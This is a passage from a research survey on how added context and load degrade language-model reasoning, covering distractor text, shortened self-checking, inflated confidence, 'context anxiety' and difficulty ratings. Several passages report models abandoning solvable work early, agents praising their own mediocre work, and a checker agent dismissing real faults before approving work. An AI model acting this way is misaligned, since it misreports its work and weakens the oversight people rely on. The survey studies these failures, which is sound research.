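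GPT-4o often misread passives in the dual task after getting them right in the other two conditions. For all three models that shifted, the most frequent errors of this kind came from sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift" and "The uncle bought the nephew for the toy". Like the passives, these sentences become sensible when their function words ("to" and "for" here) are removed. "The cocktail blended the bartender" remains implausible because the cocktail still comes first. The errors are most common where word order and plausibility both favor the wrong answer, which is better evidence for a heuristic than the drop in accuracy alone. German readers showed a related pattern in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, interpreting implausible sentences as if the writer had swapped two function words rather than two nouns.

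A habit of saying yes might explain some of these errors, since the three models made more of them when the correct answer was no. But it can't explain them all, because it would help when an implausible sentence is followed by a question whose correct answer is yes, such as "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?" On questions with that answer, all seven models still had a wider gap in the dual task than in either other condition, because accuracy on implausible sentences fell.

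### Longer sentences and deeper nesting

Making sentences longer does not seem to have the same effect. The dual-task sentences come from *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024), which varied whether the key clause stood alone or with one or two others. Human accuracy fell from 92.8% with the clause alone to 86.2% with one other and 80.9% with two. But people did almost as well on implausible sentences as on plausible ones (85.4% and 87.9% overall), so their errors did not come from choosing the sensible reading.

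The language models in that study were versions of BERT, an older and much smaller type of network. The full version's accuracy also fell with length, from 74.1% to 65.1%. It used the shortcut of treating a statement as true if its words overlapped with the original sentence. For constructions with three nouns, it recognized only 7.0% of the false statements as false, compared with about 50% for guessing. Extra training on 800 similar examples raised its agreement with human answers from 74.3% to 84.3%, so a lack of suitable training examples may explain much of the problem.

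Emura and Sugawara conclude that having a second task matters more than sentence length. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on comparing people and BERT in one study with much larger models in another. Their own experiment used only the longest sentences, so it can't show how GPT-4o's reliance on plausibility changes with length.

Nesting clauses inside one another produces a clearer effect. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote sentences with one to six nested clauses. Some were plausible, such as "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced". The implausible ones paired animals with actions that don't suit them, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Asked what the horse did, a model that relied on association would answer "neighed". The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the easiest questions, which ask who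 did what.

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, extended thinking | Implausible, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without extended thinking, Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences grows from 3.8 points to 37.9 at six clauses. With extended thinking, the gap at six clauses is only 2.7 points, so Claude could usually work out the structure when it reasoned first. Reasoning didn't narrow the gap in every model. It helped DeepSeek and Gemini more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

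Nesting is intrinsic load, because it is part of the sentence that the question is about. This comparison is also less controlled than the one with the sums, because the plausible and implausible sentences use different verbs. A string such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared" would be hard to follow even if every animal in it behaved normally, so part of the growing gap may come from the wording.

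The models' reasoning traces show several kinds of failure on these sentences. In one, Gemini chose a verb that made sense instead of the one the grammar required. In another, it declined to give an implausible answer that the sentence supported. DeepSeek and Claude sometimes counted the characters in a sentence correctly and then rejected the count. On one type of question, about the consequences of a character's involvement, the models did worse when the sentence was plausible (14.8% correct) than when it was implausible (20.4%), apparently because they relied on familiar associations instead of the actual chain of events.

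### Why a heuristic answer can read well

A model has no separate mechanism for guesses that would mark them as guesses. The process that produces its correct answers, one likely token after another, also produces its wrong ones. The plausible reading is often the more expected text, too. Madhusudan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave implausible pairings of nouns and verbs higher *surprisal*, defined for a word $w$ as

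$$-\log P(w \mid \text{preceding text}) .$$

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research that traces some failures to training on next-token prediction, which favours completing familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning.

Together, these points suggest that a heuristic answer should be as fluent as a correct one. None of the experiments described here tests this inference. Emura and Sugawara did not ask for confidence, and the answers they scored on their comprehension questions were single words, too short to differ in fluency. The inference fits cases in which a wrong answer comes with an intact explanation. If it is right, measures based on token probabilities could also miss heuristic errors, because the model would give the wrong answer a high probability.

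### Whether "heuristic" is the right word

Emura and Sugawara call the shift *rational inference* under limited resources. The idea is that a reader who allows for mistakes in the text should sometimes prefer a sensible message to a literal one. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives the example "the mother gave the candle the daughter", which people often read as if a "to" had gone missing. For an intended message $m$ and the words received $u$,

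$$P(m \mid u) \propto P(m)\,P(u \mid m) .$$

Suppose that writers are 10,000 times as likely to mean that bartenders blend cocktails as that cocktails blend bartenders, and that one in 1,000 writers who mean the first accidentally writes the second. When a reader sees the second, the writer is then ten times as likely to have meant the first. If only one writer in 100,000 makes that mistake, the literal reading is ten times as likely.

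This account offers another explanation for why four models shifted in the noisy condition, and it doesn't require a shortage of capacity. Numbers scattered through a sentence are a sign that the text is corrupted, which is a reason to trust its exact wording less. The account doesn't explain the further shift in GPT-4o, because the noisy and dual tasks contain the same numbers. "Rational" also fits the task poorly, since the prompt includes a worked example in which a refrigerator paints a carpenter and the correct answer follows the literal wording. The experiment also doesn't show that the models ran out of any internal resource, because it measured only their answers.

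The shortcuts that models use on harder problems can be sound. *SenseMath* (2026) gave models calculations that had a valid quick method. When prompted to reason step by step, the models used it more often as the problems got harder, in 20–39% of replies with four-digit numbers and 37–59% with 16-digit numbers.

### One name for several failures

"Overload" may also group together failures that have little in common. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared two kinds of memory interference, in which new information disrupts recall of old information or the reverse. Models that resisted one kind did not reliably resist the other (the correlation was 0.21), and larger models did better mainly at recalling the old information despite the new. Adapala saw models fail differently on the same questions. Under high load, Gemini typically found only two of the three facts it needed, while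 Llama and Mistral gave irrelevant or empty replies.

Errors can follow a clear pattern without coming from a heuristic. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, asked 15 models whether each item in a sequence matched the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Their errors concentrated on items that had appeared at a neighbouring position, as if the models counted any recent item as a match. But when models missed a real match, the attention heads that do the task were usually attending to the correct earlier item. Gong concludes that competing items interfered after the model had located the right one. If so, the models made these errors while carrying out the full procedure, not by replacing it with a shortcut.

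Counting errors show a similar mixture in newer models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in a string. The models lost count abruptly, at a median of 50 items, and many of their wrong answers beyond that point were round numbers, which look like estimates. But in one test, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its limit were exactly 100 too low. Estimates are unlikely to miss by the same amount so often, so Gemini was probably still counting and had lost a hundred.

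Dai and Fan also added second tasks and compared them with controls of the same length. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 67% as far as usual when it also had to follow a chain of links, but close to its normal length with the controls. Gemini's largest drop, to 81% with a different task, was not clearly distinguishable from the effect of a control. Most other combinations of model and task did no more harm than the controls, so a second task doesn't reliably use up a general capacity.

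The failures also differ between models. Emura and Sugawara could not explain why GPT-4o shifted in the dual task and GPT-4.1 did not. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), o3-mini kept making the same shortcut error about where characters in a story believed an object was, while DeepSeek-R1 often got lost retelling the story and never answered. It is also unclear whether heuristic errors become more common as models improve. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on logic problems and found that a larger share of stronger models' errors were predictable, human-like fallacies rather than scattered mistakes. But Hägele and colleagues found that on the hardest questions, larger models' errors tended, if anything, to be more scattered.

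There is moderate evidence that some models rely more on plausibility and less on function words when they have to solve sums while reading. The direct evidence comes from one experiment, which found a clear effect in GPT-4o and small ones in two other models. The nesting results point the same way for intrinsic load. The evidence that models in general turn to heuristics under load is weak, and neither result justifies assuming that a wrong answer under load came from a heuristic. The accuracy scores on the shuffled tart problems don't show whether the models used heuristics, because they don't record which wrong numbers the models gave.

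## How extra context shortens checking and raises confidence

A reasoning model often reaches a candidate answer early in its reasoning trace and spends most of the remaining tokens checking it. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov et al.) found that irrelevant text in the prompt mainly shortens this checking. A model that gives a confident wrong answer may therefore have followed the full procedure rather than a heuristic, made a mistake, and stopped before the check that would have caught it.

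### One problem in four settings

In the main experiment, five reasoning models each attempted 400 olympiad-level maths problems with short answers. They attempted every problem in four settings: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays marked as old data, as the second turn of a conversation that began with an unrelated problem, and as one of two problems to solve in the same reply. The models could write up to 80,000 tokens of reasoning in every setting, so they almost never reached the limit. The table gives accuracy and average reasoning tokens for three of the models. For the two-problem prompt, the token count is half the total.

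| Setting | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73.8%, 24,180 | 74.5%, 28,771 | 82.8%, 23,090 |
| After Shakespeare | 64.0%, 11,876 | 67.8%, 16,415 | 80.3%, 19,879 |
| Second turn | 69.3%, 19,831 | 67.0%, 17,404 | 82.5%, 21,693 |
| One of two problems | 64.0%, 17,408 | 62.4%, 20,165 | 67.0%, 13,653 |

*ConPress* (2026), which studies prompts that contain several questions, expresses this kind of shortening as a compression rate:

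$$\rho = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{loaded}}}{L_{\text{alone}}},$$

where $L$ is the length of the reasoning about one question. With Shakespeare in the prompt, $\rho$ is 0.51 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.43 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.14 for Gemini. The pattern has exceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote slightly more than usual when an olympiad problem came as a second turn, and still lost 2 points.

When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B shortened their reasoning and lost accuracy by about as much as they had with the plays. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, just a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions shortened it by about half.

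Shorter reasoning explains only part of the lost accuracy. The Shakespeare prompt and the two-problem prompt each lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 9.8 points, although the first shortened its reasoning by 51% and the second by 28%. Similar cuts in reasoning can also lead to very different losses in accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini wrote 74% fewer tokens in a second turn, the largest cut in the study, and lost less than one point. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% fewer tokens with the Shakespeare prompt, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

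*Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports a harmless version of the effect. Across 13 datasets, two models used fewer reasoning tokens when they received questions in batches, and their accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Some of the reduction came from the prompt, which included an instruction to plan ahead "to answer cheaply and efficiently".

A simple model shows why the same cut can be harmless on one set of problems and costly on another. Let $q$ be the chance that the first candidate answer is wrong, $s$ the chance that the model then checks it, and $r$ the chance that a check repairs a wrong answer. If checks never spoil a correct answer,

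$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q) + q\,s\,r .$$

Suppose that load lowers $s$ from 0.8 to 0.5 and that half the checks on wrong answers succeed. A model whose first candidate is wrong 5% of the time loses less than one point of accuracy, while a model whose first candidate is wrong 40% of the time loses six. Measured losses follow this pattern: when Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without Shakespeare, accuracy dropped mostly on the problems of medium and high difficulty. This may also be why extra length lowered accuracy so little on the tart-style problems in CogLoadBench, which models usually solve at the first attempt.

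### Where the missing tokens come from

The researchers marked where the model first stated a candidate answer in each MATH-500 trace to find out which part of the reasoning disappears. The table shows the average number of tokens before and after that point, for the problem alone and with Shakespeare in the prompt.

| Model | Up to the first candidate answer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 → 698 | 2,624 → 1,677 |
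| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 → 516 | 4,115 → 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 → 638 | 1,273 → 589 |

With extra context, models write fewer tokens, and 90% to 97% of the reduction comes after the first candidate answer. Qwen3-32B also became more likely to stop as soon as it had stated a final answer, from 57% of the time when it saw the problem alone to 68% when Shakespeare text came before it.

The traces contain no sign that the plays confused the model. In one geometry problem, Qwen3-32B's trace mentions that Coriolanus becomes consul and is exiled, includes a remark that this is irrelevant to the question, and returns to the geometry. A person checking that trace for harm from the extra text would probably conclude that there was none.

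Comparing whole traces doesn't rule out that the reasoning written after Shakespeare needed less checking because it was more convincing. To test this, the researchers held the reasoning fixed. They took nearly finished traces, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B generate 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt.

| In the new 64 tokens | No extra text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
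|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ends | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| Contains "wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Contains "but" | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| Contains "maybe" | 23% | 17% | 9% |

One of the problems asks how many divisors 196 has. With no extra text, the model confirmed that the answer was 9 and proposed to check once more. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the same reasoning, it confirmed the 9 and wrote its final answer. Both answers are correct, which is typical of an easy test set. If the candidate answer had been wrong, skipping the extra check would have meant losing a chance to catch the error.

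Because the reasoning up to the cut is identical, the difference must come from the prompt. This evidence is strong for Qwen3-32B but uneven across other models. Gemma 4 31B ended 16.1% of its Shakespeare traces within 64 tokens whether or not the plays were still in the prompt. An earlier conversation turn raised that figure to 32.9%. Shakespeare did shorten Gemma's reasoning overall, so its effect must come before the last 64 tokens of the trace.

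Rodionov and colleagues don't explain how the extra text produces this effect inside the network. The effect is much stronger when the model reasons before answering. Adding Shakespeare's text to the prompt shortened Qwen3.5-27B's output by 53% in thinking mode and by 19% with thinking switched off. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Every version trained to reason showed the effect, including the earliest. The version without that training wrote slightly more when the prompt contained extra text.

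### Higher confidence in the same reasoning

To test confidence, the researchers again deleted the last 64 tokens of each trace, but this time inserted a request for Qwen3-32B to rate how likely its partial solution was to be correct. The table shows how often it chose the top phrase, "Almost certain", which covers 90% to 100%.

| Reasoning written | Rated with no extra text | Rated after 128 tokens | Rated after 16,000 tokens |
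|---|---|---|---|
| With the problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

Higher confidence may still be well calibrated. Rodionov and colleagues did not measure calibration, and they don't give Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MATH-500. Olmo 3, a much smaller model, solved 95.2% of the same problems alone and 93.2% with Shakespeare added. If Qwen3-32B does about as well, "Almost certain" is the right label for most of its solutions. Suppose "Almost certain" means 95% and every other reply was the next phrase down, meaning 85%. Qwen3-32B's average confidence then rises from 91.2% without the extra text to 94.0% with it. It would be slightly underconfident in the first case and close to calibrated in the second.

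Reported confidence should still have stayed level or fallen instead of rising. Sixteen thousand tokens of Shakespeare can't make a piece of algebra more likely to be correct, and evidence from other models indicates that they make the final answer slightly less reliable. On harder problems, where the same kind of text lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by as much as 21 points, a similar rise in confidence would add directly to overconfidence, but the confidence test covered only MATH-500.

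Extra text reduced checking, and the table's two rows show that it also made the rating less sensitive to how much checking had been done. When Qwen3-32B rated traces with no extra text in the prompt, it gave the top rating to 62.0% of those it had written with the problem alone, but to only 41.2% of the shorter, less checked ones it had written after Shakespeare. This gap of about 21 points suggests that the rating reflected the amount of checking. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, the gap shrank to 5 points.

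The effect looks smaller in the paper's appendix, where the model gave a number from 0 to 99 instead of a phrase. The share of top scores for traces written with the problem alone rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%. Since the model nearly always chose 98 or 99, its average score rose by about 0.05, which is too small for any threshold to detect. The phrases exaggerate this shift because the boundary between the top two phrases falls where the model's answers lie.

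Another test in the appendix suggests that the effect is not limited to finished solutions. The researchers cut each trace in half, so that the model rated work with much of the checking still to come. For traces written with the problem alone, the share of top ratings rose from 38.0% to 57.8% when the long text was included.

### Attempts to restore the checking

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for more effort. Rodionov and colleagues tried several prompts and report the best, which demands "absolute maximum" effort and tells the model to test its logic against every edge case. With Shakespeare in the context, this prompt lengthened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from 11,876 tokens to 13,494. It also lengthened reasoning on problems given alone, so Shakespeare still shortened the reasoning by the same 51%. Accuracy with Shakespeare went from 64.0% to 61.8% for that model, from 67.8% to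 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma. With 400 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the two gains are encouraging but could be partly due to chance.

A more forceful method is to stop the model from finishing. The researchers took the reasoning that two models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, added "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the models continue with the plays either kept or removed.

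| Accuracy on olympiad problems | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| After Shakespeare, no intervention | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Forced check, Shakespeare kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Forced check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone throughout | 72.7% | 74.5% |

Both models checked for longer without the plays in the prompt. Gemma recovered most of the loss when it checked without the plays, but little when it checked with them. Qwen3.5-27B stayed 6 points short with the plays and about 5 points short without them.

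As a third remedy, the researchers further trained an Olmo 3 reasoning model on a tenth of its original reasoning data, with Shakespeare or unrelated conversation placed before most of the examples. This almost entirely restored the length of its reasoning. After 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, the model wrote 2,806 tokens per MATH-500 problem, up from 1,908 before retraining, and its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.8%. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, it wrote 2,606 tokens, up from 1,611, but its accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%. The retrained model scored 96.1% on problems presented alone.

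A model can learn to produce text that looks like checking without catching many more errors. A developer who monitored only the length of the reasoning would have thought the problem was solved.

### Effort that falls as puzzles get harder

All of these tests kept the problem the same and changed the text around it. An earlier and much-debated paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), varied the problem itself. It tested reasoning models from early 2025 on four kinds of puzzle that a researcher can enlarge step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 3 disks need 7 and 10 disks need 1,023.

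At first, the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed to about zero. Most were still far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The decline was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this decline as a limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-tested two of the puzzles, suggests instead that the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish and so reduced their effort.

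*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the models were deliberately shortening their answers. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". In a small trial, several models did very well on the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi when the prompt asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves. The paper also points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could only fail them.

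Lawsen was right about the river crossings, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from a revised version of their paper. Lawsen's argument about length is weaker. At Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, an answer for 8 disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit, yet models were already failing at that size. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the real limit and suggests that models may misjudge how much they can write.

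The revised paper adds that in the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, the first illegal move typically comes around move 40 of 255. A model that was only abbreviating its answer would list correct moves and then stop. The models also failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves, which is too short to need abbreviating. Their success at writing programs for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't show that they could carry out all 255 moves correctly, because the recursive solution is a standard textbook exercise that they could write down without working through the moves.

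Models probably do reason less partly to avoid long answers, but that can't explain the collapse in accuracy. Whatever the cause, the length of the reasoning is an unreliable warning signal, because a short trace can mean that the problem was easy, that it was far too hard, or that the prompt contained a lot of unrelated text, such as Shakespeare.

### Context anxiety

In 2025 Cognition rebuilt Devin, its coding agent, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and noticed a related habit, which it called *context anxiety*. According to Cognition's report, as summarised in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025), the model tracked how much context it had used and summarised aggressively near the end. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) reports that the model rushed and took shortcuts as it neared its estimated limit, and that its estimates of the space left were precise but too low. The term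 describes what the model writes and does, and is not evidence that it feels anything.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks. They used other models to search the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. They then separated failures where the model gave up for that reason from failures where it tried and got the moves wrong.

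| Model | Failures where the model gave up over length |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained a complaint about length. The researchers also asked each model afterward how many tokens its answer had taken. Models whose reasoning contained such a complaint overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads models to abandon puzzles they could solve.

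The models gave their estimates only after they had answered, so the order of events is uncertain. A model that has just written that an answer is too long might give a high estimate just for that reason. Some of the complaints were also justified. By the paper's figures, Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks would take roughly 102,000 tokens, well over the 64,000 those models could write. The answer for 10 disks would have fitted easily, at about 26,000 tokens.

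The detector also disagreed with the consensus of three human readers, flagging 21% of the traces it should have passed and missing 20% of those it should have flagged. The low figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

When the model had complained about length, its correct answers were 54% longer in Tower of Hanoi but shorter in a second task, finding the shortest path across a grid. The lower accuracy appeared in both tasks, so that result is better supported.

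Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on correct traces without complaints about length, using only puzzles with an even number of disks, reduced such complaints. On puzzles with 7 disks, the detected rate of complaints fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so most of the failures there had evidently not come from giving up too soon. Accuracy rose more on small grids in the path-finding task, from 3.3% to 30.0%.

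A model's unprompted remark that its answer will be too long is a kind of self-report. Such remarks tend to become more common as success becomes less likely, which makes them a better warning than the confidence ratings in the Shakespeare test, which rise under load. But they concern the answer's length rather than its correctness, and they predict failure partly because the model stops trying after making them.

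Newer Claude models seem to do this much less. In a post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early so persistently that engineers had to clear its context and hand the task to a fresh agent. They could drop those resets with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes them as having become "dead weight". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that this later model still occasionally trims its own work or suggests starting a new session when a session gets very long, most often when the surrounding software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide recommends hiding the countdown or telling the model that it has plenty of context left. These are Anthropic's observations of its own products, without published rates.

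They also concern stopping early, and an agent that no longer stops early may still check too little. The coding-agent post describes agents that confidently praised their own work when a person could see that it was mediocre. The Fable 5 guide advises developers to have separate agents with a fresh context do the checking, because these tend to do better than self-critique. That fits the result with Gemma, whose forced check worked best once the plays were gone. But a separate checker isn't automatically strict. Early in the coding-agent project, Claude found real faults in another agent's work, then dismissed them and approved the work. Its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt.

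## Difficulty ratings when a problem contains a misleading passage

The Shakespeare tests added thousands of tokens that were hard to mistake for part of a maths problem. Akimitsu's economics experiment added a few dozen words that sound like economics and are easy to mistake for part of the problem, but have no bearing on the answer. The models also rated the difficulty of each version, so the experiment directly tests whether ratings rise when a change to the prompt causes more errors.

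### Sixty problems in four versions

The problems cover graduate microeconomics, including monopoly, labour supply, bargaining and signalling. Each has one verifiable answer and a full worked solution. The median problem is 226 words long, and the irrelevant passage adds a median of 37. Akimitsu also varied whether the prompt ended with "Provide a complete explanation.", so each problem has four versions. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times in separate calls. A judge model, Grok 4.3, marked most of the 45,402 scored replies against the verified answers, and a second judge agreed with 97.6% of the verdicts it rechecked.

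Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't end up in training data, but an invented one shows how such a passage can mislead. A monopolist can sell $Q$ units at a price of $100 - Q$, and each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is highest where the revenue from one more unit, $100 - 2Q$, equals that cost, so the firm should make 40 units. The problem might also say that the firm's machines, which it cannot resell, cost it an average of 10 per unit last year. The firm can't recover that money whatever it does next, so the answer is still 40. A solver who mistakenly adds the 10 to the cost gets $100 - 2Q = 30$ and, with no further errors, answers 35.

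| Version | Correct answer | Reasoning matches the solution | Explanation given | Answer follows from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, explanation requested | 62.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| With passage, explanation requested | 49.1% | 45.9% | 92.4% | 84.6% |
| Clean, no request | 55.2% | – | 61.2% | – |
| With passage, no request | 43.6% | – | 55.3% | – |

Across the four versions, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (standard error 2.7), or about one correct answer in five. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, while the most affected model lost 27.3. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the passage's effect.

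More capable models lost about as many points as less capable ones when a problem contained a misleading passage. Across all 38 models, the correlation between accuracy on clean problems and points lost was 0.00. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance.

A lenient or confused judge is unlikely to explain the loss, because it was larger (21.0 points) on replies that a fixed rule could mark. Because the problems are private, readers can't check that every passage is irrelevant, although Akimitsu offers the problems to researchers on request. If a few passages could reasonably change the problem, some of the "wrong" answers would be defensible.

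### Wrong answers that look normal

When asked for an explanation, the models gave one about as often with the passage as without it, and their answers followed from their reasoning about as often too. The table also gives a lower limit on how many wrong answers had coherent reasoning. With the passage, 50.9% of replies were wrong and 15.4% failed the coherence check. Even if every reply that failed the check was wrong, 35.5% of replies were wrong but coherent, about 70% of the errors. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the steps would pass these replies.

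When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, the share of models' replies that included one anyway fell slightly, from 61.2% to 55.3%. A developer might notice this drop over thousands of replies, but many correct replies also lack an explanation, so a missing explanation is weak evidence that any single reply is wrong.

The passage also affected how often a model repeated its answer. Akimitsu scored consistency over the five runs as $(5-a)/5$, where $a$ is the number of times the answer changed. With the passage, this score fell by 0.015 for models that reason by default and rose by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. The models with no reasoning mode also became less accurate, so Akimitsu concludes that they repeat the same wrong answer more often, which would weaken repeated sampling as a check. This rise is small, about one fewer change of answer in every twelve sets of five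 runs, and it comes from only five models.

The models also didn't use more resources on the problems that the passage made them more likely to get wrong. The table shows the passage's estimated effect when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation.

| Models | Tokens in the reply | Cost | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 | −3% | −4% | −12% |
| Reason by default (17) | −2% | +3% | −4% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | −6% | −7% | −17% |
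| No reasoning mode (5) | −13% | −18% | −23% |

For all 38 models together, only the drop in response time is statistically clear, and it shrinks to about 3% when the prompt requests an explanation. Response times most likely dropped because models wrote out less working unprompted when the passage was present, and shorter replies take less time. An alarm triggered by unusually high spending or long replies would miss these errors.

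In *Lost in the Noise*, models wrote more reasoning as a distractor became more similar to the question, and their accuracy fell. The distractor's length didn't explain the extra reasoning, which may have come from checking whether the similar text was relevant. Models wrote less reasoning in the Shakespeare tests, so added text can make a model write more, less or about the same amount while it makes more mistakes.

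### Ratings given without solving

The models gave their 1-to-10 difficulty ratings in separate conversations, where they were told not to solve the problems. Ratings of the clean versions averaged 5.88, with a standard deviation of 2.12, so the models did not give every problem the same rating.

The models' ratings still predicted success poorly. The correlation between a model's rating of a clean problem and its accuracy on it was −0.185, so the ratings account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The table divides the 2,157 rated pairs of model and problem into quartiles by the rating of the clean version, though the groups are uneven in size. The last column shows the share of pairs in which the model failed all ten attempts at the clean problem.

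| Rating of the clean version | Pairs | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with passage | Loss in points | Never solved clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 565 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 617 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 604 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 371 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The models could pick out a group of hard problems, but among problems rated below about 6.5, they were no more likely to solve the ones they rated easier. With the misleading passage added, accuracy was almost the same in the first and third groups, although their ratings differed by several points.

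The misleading passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models rated easy. In Akimitsu's regression, accuracy falls by 19.5 points at a rating of 2 and by 8.8 points at a rating of 8. This is partly because a model that never solves the clean problem cannot do worse when the passage is added, and such model-problem pairs are three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. When Akimitsu excludes them, the estimated change per rating point shrinks from 1.8 to 1.35 percentage points and is only marginally significant. When the sample includes only pairs in which the model solved the clean problem at least half the time, the estimate drops to 0.9 and is no longer significant. The passage therefore probably does lower accuracy more on problems rated easy, but how much more is uncertain.

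Akimitsu's most striking result has the weakest support. On average, the models rated versions with the misleading passage 0.181 points easier than the clean versions (standard error 0.100, p = 0.071). The result misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.38 to +0.02, so the experiment does not establish that a misleading passage lowers models' difficulty ratings.

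The interval does make a substantial average rise in the ratings very unlikely. On the clean problems, accuracy was about 30 points lower in the hardest group than in the second, and the midpoints of their rating ranges are 3.2 points apart. At that rate, a 12-point loss of accuracy would correspond to a rise of about 1.3 rating points. The upper end of the interval is far below that, so the ratings fail the load test even if they did not really fall.

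### Sending the hardest-rated problems to a reviewer

We can use the quartiles to estimate how this would affect a team that has time to check only some of a model's answers. Suppose the team reviews every answer in the hardest-rated group, which is 17% of the pairs, and catches every error there. Each pair counts equally and gets one attempt, so the expected number of mistakes is the number of pairs times the error rate.

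| Rating of the clean version | Errors, clean | Errors, with passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 189 | 288 |
| 4.2–6.5 | 199 | 288 |
| 6.6–7.5 | 245 | 307 |
| 7.6–9.5 (reviewed) | 230 | 252 |
| Total | 863 | 1,135 |

On the clean problems, the team catches 230 of 863 errors, or 27%. Choosing the same number of answers at random would catch 17%, so the ratings help. On problems with the misleading passage, the team catches 22% of the errors. It misses 883, up 39% from 633, because most of the new errors are in the groups that nobody checks. If the team also reviews the next group, it checks 45% of all answers and catches 55% of the errors on clean problems and 49% of those on problems with the passage.

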